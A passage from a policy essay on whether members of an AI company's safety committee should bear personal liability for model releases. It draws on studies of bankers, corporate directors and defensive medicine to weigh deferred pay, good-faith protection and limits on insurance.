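It also assumes that a careful member is as likely to pay as a careless one. Suppose checking the raw test results takes two weeks of a member's time, worth $20,000, and the risk of a disaster is 1%. If, after a disaster, careless members pay $5 million half the time and careful ones never pay, checking saves her an expected $25,000, which is more than it costs. If courts can barely tell the two apart, and careful members pay 40% of the time, checking saves her only $5,000. She would do better to skip the work, or to refuse the release and avoid the risk. A smaller penalty can therefore produce more careful work than a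 larger one if courts apply it more accurately.

### When bankers had less to lose

There is good historical evidence that people take more risks when less of their own wealth is at stake. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the older marriage law, a husband controlled most of his wife's property, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected the wife's property in later marriages. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have different amounts to lose if their banks failed, simply because one had married before the law changed and the other after.

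Some bank managers had less personal liability because they married after a change in marital property law. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to recognise losses. In the depression that began in 1873, these banks lost more capital and deposits than others.

Bankers who married later would tend to be younger, and younger men may take more risks anyway. But age does not easily explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

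This result is probably a better guide to the direction of liability's effect on a safety committee than to its size. These bankers ran their banks, made many loans and could see within a few years which borrowers had failed to pay. Members of a safety committee might make three major decisions a year and never learn whether a model they refused was dangerous. Liability can make them want to avoid a disaster, but they have much less opportunity than the bankers had to learn how.

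### How rarely directors pay

Modern outside directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the company, have much less to fear than those bankers. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) looked for cases in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. It found 13 over 25 years, of which only one, the Trans Union case, followed a trial. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* reports that such payments are also rare in other countries, although their laws differ greatly.

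Two of the 13 cases were settlements over the accounting frauds at WorldCom and Enron. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million between them, and ten Enron directors paid $14.5 million. There was no evidence that any of these directors had knowingly taken part in the frauds. The pension fund that led the WorldCom suit insisted on personal payments as a message to other boards.

Black and colleagues thought that directors with good insurance were at serious risk only in a "perfect storm", in which the company is insolvent, the expected damages exceed its insurance, investors have a large and strong claim under securities law, and the people most to blame are rich enough to be worth pursuing.

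An AI disaster could easily meet the first condition, because $100 billion of harm would exhaust any normal insurance policy. The securities claim is less likely, since it would have to concern what the company told investors rather than the release itself. A company that sells shares to the public is more exposed to such claims, because its directors can be liable for false statements in the prospectus, including statements about safety.

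Most outside directors are therefore in much the same position as the insured member in the example. They mainly risk the time and unpleasantness of a lawsuit and damage to their reputation. These risks still seem to affect how they behave. *Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (2015) presents evidence that liability laws matter even though insurance removes most of directors' financial risk.

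*Outside Director Liability: A Policy Analysis*, a companion article by the same three scholars, suggests that almost no personal liability can be good policy where reputation and other pressures keep directors vigilant. This is a serious argument against making committee members pay, but it depends on outsiders being able to see what the members did. OpenAI's SSC works in confidence, and the public learned of its two requests for delay only because its chair testified at a trial. If a company published its members' votes and reasons after each release, with sensitive details removed, concern for reputation could create some of the same pressure as liability without costing members their savings.

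### Doctors who fear a lawsuit

American doctors have faced the threat of lawsuits for decades, and researchers have closely studied how it changes doctors' decisions. Some states have passed laws that limit malpractice claims, for example by capping the damages a patient can win. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared states that had passed such laws with states that had not, using records of elderly patients in hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990.

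Direct limits on liability, such as caps on damages, reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the treatment given before the limits had apparently protected doctors more than patients. Kessler (1999) reported in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* that the extra treatment cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

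Soldiers cannot sue over careless treatment in a military hospital, but their families can. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared the two groups, also drawing on closures of base hospitals, which changed where patients received care. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5% without measurable harm to patients.

Other research gives more support to liability. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found more preventable harm in hospitals after states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. The study covered five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005, according to an abstract that Public Citizen published. But *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena) estimated that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care.

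Fear of lawsuits seems to make doctors do more, but only part of the extra work seems to help patients. One reason may be that the system is bad at identifying careless doctors. Kessler cites research in which only one in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the cases that led to compensation showed no evidence of negligence. If liability worked similarly for committee members, checking the evidence would do little to protect them from being held liable.

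Courts would probably be worse at judging AI release decisions than medical ones. Doctors have textbooks, professional standards and thousands of similar patients to compare with, while a committee may be judging the first model of its kind.

The pressures on doctors also differ from those on committee members. Health insurance pays for most extra tests, so neither doctor nor patient has much reason to refuse them, but a safety committee that asks for another month of testing will immediately face objections from managers who wanted to launch. Doctors may also earn more by providing risky treatment, and according to *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, the risk of a lawsuit can counteract that incentive. For the same reason, liability is more useful for an executive with a large shareholding than for a professor on a fixed fee.

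### Who would still take the job?

Well-qualified people may decline to serve on a committee if they could lose their home over one mistake. Independent directors in India began to face a similar risk in April 2014, when a new company law made them liable for wrongdoing that happened with their knowledge and consent, or because they had not acted diligently. The law also barred companies from reimbursing them for these liabilities.

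Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, followed companies on India's main stock exchange. The share of independent directors who left their boards rose from 10.2% in the year before the law to 13.9% in its first year, then fell to 8.6% in its second. The liability of directors who worked for the company had not changed, and their turnover rose only slightly. Other new rules for boards arrived at about the same time, but the researchers checked these and concluded that they did not explain the departures.

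About 86% of India's independent directors stayed that first year, but the law drove away some of the people companies most needed. Academics and directors with degrees in accounting, finance or law had been less likely than others to leave before the law, but became more likely to leave afterwards. Departures also rose more at companies that outsiders find hard to monitor, such as those in industries that spend heavily on research, and frontier AI developers are an extreme example of such companies.

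The law also had benefits. Directors who had often missed meetings were more likely to leave, and those who stayed attended more often. Better attendance is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the directors understood the reports.

In 1999, by contrast, the federal appeals court for nine western US states made it harder for investors to sue over misleading financial statements. Investors now needed specific facts that strongly suggested "deliberate recklessness". New suits in those states fell by 43% from the first half of the year to the second, while they rose elsewhere.

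*Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* (Masulis, Shen and Zou, 2024) compared 542 companies in the western states with 542 similar companies elsewhere, for three years before and after the ruling. New independent directors at the western companies became better qualified, mainly in their business experience. But the improvement came only from people who were not already directors or senior executives of a public company. The paper found little sign that lower liability persuaded good directors to stay.

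Many of the best candidates for an AI company's safety committee are academics, former government officials or technical researchers who have never sat on a public company's board. Lower liability seems to attract such newcomers, so a harsh liability rule could do more damage to a safety committee than to an ordinary board.

Committee work can also frighten people more than other board work. Masulis and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by the American Association of Bank Directors. About a quarter of responding banks said that, in the previous five years, fear of personal liability had led someone to turn down a board seat, resign, or refuse or leave a place on the loan committee. The association campaigns for bank directors, so its survey isn't neutral. Still, a loan committee, like a safety committee, approves particular risks that can go badly wrong.

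Greater liability can occasionally attract better people. *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that Delaware companies added independent members to their pay committees after a Delaware ruling, *Investors Bancorp*, increased the risk of lawsuits over directors' pay. The new members had more degrees and professional certificates or larger networks. Companies may have wanted better members to avoid lawsuits, or people without the right expertise may have become unwilling to serve.

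The usual remedy for the recruitment problem is to make members liable only for recklessness or concealment, not for honest mistakes or ordinary carelessness. The 1999 ruling suggests that this would help recruitment. But Masulis and colleagues cite a study that found companies in the western states had to correct their accounts more often after the ruling than similar companies elsewhere.

Recklessness is also a difficult standard to apply to AI. It usually means someone knew about a serious risk and unjustifiably ignored it. A safety committee always knows about serious risks, because staff list them in the report. The argument in court would therefore be about whether taking the risk was justified, and experts disagree about that. A law could avoid much of this argument by specifying the forbidden conduct, such as approving a model without opening the required test results or hiding a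 failed test from other members.

Delaware's test of bad faith is already close to recklessness, so this remedy would change little for directors there unless it came with a penalty that insurance doesn't cover.

### Would members refuse everything?

A member with no shares and heavy liability has a financial reason to refuse every release, but the medical evidence suggests a milder result. Doctors who feared lawsuits kept treating patients but spent somewhat more, and Kessler reported that the threat of lawsuits affected their use of diagnostic tests more than their choice of treatment. Committee members would probably also ask for more tests before approving a release. Some of those tests would be worthwhile, but the delays could add up, as they do at research ethics boards.

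Doctors, though, have a strong reason to keep treating people, since that is how they earn their living. A part-time committee member earns the same fee whether or not the company releases anything. She may feel some duty to the people who would benefit from the model, but they won't sue her if she vetoes its release.

The best answer to this problem is to protect members who document their good-faith judgement. Before voting, each member would write a page or two on what she had read, the strongest argument against the release and the reasons for her vote. If the statement was honest and she had examined the required evidence, a court could not hold her liable just because the model later caused harm.

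In the example, this brings a careful member's chance of having to pay close to zero. It works best if she also owns no shares, because she then doesn't gain from approving or have to fear paying for an honest mistake, and can vote on the evidence. If she keeps her shares, the same protection gives her a financial reason to approve almost anything, as long as she does the paperwork.

The paperwork could become the main problem. Lawyers would soon draft a standard statement, and members would copy it. Requiring each member to write her own statement before the committee meets would help, because an outside reviewer could later compare the statements and see who had thought about the evidence. Members should also give written reasons for a refusal and say what new evidence would change their minds, since refusing would otherwise be safer and less work than approving.

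### Warnings that nobody writes down

Personal liability may lead committee members to avoid written warnings, since these could later help someone sue them. A member might tell staff to call before sending anything alarming, or ask for a summary without the worst figures. Delaware's courts may count sparse records against directors, but a member worried about the next report may not think that far ahead.

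The New England bankers provide some evidence against this objection, because those with less to lose were slower to admit losses. Personal exposure may make people deal with bad news earlier. But a bad loan eventually shows up when the borrower stops paying, whereas the public might never learn that a committee approved a model despite a warning.

The law should therefore treat hiding a warning much more severely than misjudging one. Good-faith protection should cover a member who reads about a failed test, asks sensible questions and still makes the wrong decision. Members should lose that protection and face a penalty if they ask an engineer to delete the result, even if the model never harms anyone.

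Aviation has used a similar arrangement for decades. American pilots who report an unintentional rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. This gives them a reason to report mistakes that investigators might never have found. An AI company could offer members and staff similar protection for reporting a warning they had overlooked, if they did so promptly and before anyone else discovered it.

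A company can also make warnings harder to suppress by having its test software send results straight to the committee's records, where neither managers nor committee members can change them. This works for test scores but misses concerns that engineers mention only in conversation, so staff also need a way to add notes to the record without asking a manager.

### Making the committee take the blame

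Executives could use the committee to avoid blame. After a disaster, the chief executive could say that the experts had approved the model, leaving three part-time members to explain a decision they had based on his staff's report. The company might prefer members with good reputations and little time, because their approval would sound impressive and they would ask few questions.

Making only committee members liable would make this worse, because it would penalize the people with the least information and not the people with the most to gain from a release. Suppose the release would add $100 million to the value of the chief executive's shares. Even if a disaster and a $5 million penalty for him were both certain, he would still come out $95 million ahead. The penalty might not affect his decision at all, even though it would ruin a professor.

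Members' liability should therefore add to the executives' liability, not replace it. An executive who withholds an important result should be personally liable, and the committee's approval should be no defence. If a manager has to certify that the committee received all the results, the penalty for a knowingly false certificate could include a ban from running a company, since a fine may be too small to deter a very rich executive.

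A court could apply this remedy without deciding whether the release was wise. But executives could respond by sending the committee everything, leaving the failed test among 6,000 pages of routine logs. The certificate should therefore also list the worst results on the first page.

Members can also shift blame among themselves. If the public sees only the committee's joint decision, a careless member can escape blame, and a member who objected may be blamed for the others' mistake. Recording individual votes solves this because each member answers for her own vote.

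They also tempt members to vote against releases they favour. Suppose all three members privately favour a release, but each expects the other two to approve it. Each can vote no, avoid any liability and still benefit when the model goes on sale. If all three do this, the committee refuses a release that every member wanted. Requiring written reasons makes this tactic harder, because a member would have to invent an objection and defend it to colleagues. Having members sell their shares also removes their financial gain from a release that others approve.

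### Deferred pay and limits on insurance

A company could put part of a member's pay at risk instead of her savings. If it set aside $200,000 of her pay each year for five years, she would stand to lose $1 million for hiding evidence or approving a model without reading the results. With the $10,000 share gain and the one-in-two chance from the earlier example, she would approve releases with a risk below 2%. That limit is much closer to society's 1% than the insured member's 40% is.

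Deferred pay should also deter fewer candidates. Before taking the job, they would know the most they could lose, and they would never have to sell a house to pay it. The money would already be set aside, so nobody would need to spend years suing a former member for it.

Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executive bonuses that turn out to be too large after the company corrects its accounts. This applies even if the executive did nothing wrong, and the company may not reimburse her. The corrected profit figure shows how much of the bonus was excessive. A similar rule for committee members would have no such figure to rely on, so their contracts would need to list the conduct for which they forfeit their pay.

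Management should not decide whether a member loses the money, because managers could threaten to take it from members who refused to approve a release. An independent trust could hold the pay, and an outside arbitrator could decide disputes. The trust would also protect the money if a disaster bankrupted the company. The pay should be in cash, since company shares would give members another reason to approve a profitable model.

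Choosing how long to defer members' pay is hard. Many cyberattacks would be discovered within months, but a dangerous weakness in a model might remain hidden for years. A ten-year deferral would cover more of these cases, but many candidates would value pay deferred that long at much less than its face amount. The company would have to offer higher pay to attract them, which could make members more anxious to keep their seats.

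A legislature could also restrict insurance, perhaps by making members pay the first $250,000 of any damages themselves. In the example, that would lower the insured member's limit from 40% to 8%. Most of the cover would remain, so victims and shareholders would still have a source of money.

Limits like this should not apply to legal costs. Black and colleagues use "can't afford to win" to describe cases in which an insolvent company has too little insurance to pay for its directors' defence. Even a director who has done nothing wrong may then pay to settle because fighting the case would cost more. If a safety committee's members had no cover for legal costs, a weak lawsuit could hurt them as much as a strong one.

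Settlements also make the limit on damages hard to design. If members must pay only after a court finds them reckless, they will seldom pay, because most cases settle first. If they must also contribute to every settlement, careful members may pay $250,000 to end a suit they would have won. A ban on insurance suits a regulator's fines better than damages, as in Britain's regime for senior bank managers. The regulator has to set out what the individual did wrong, and the fine can be large enough to hurt without ruining them.
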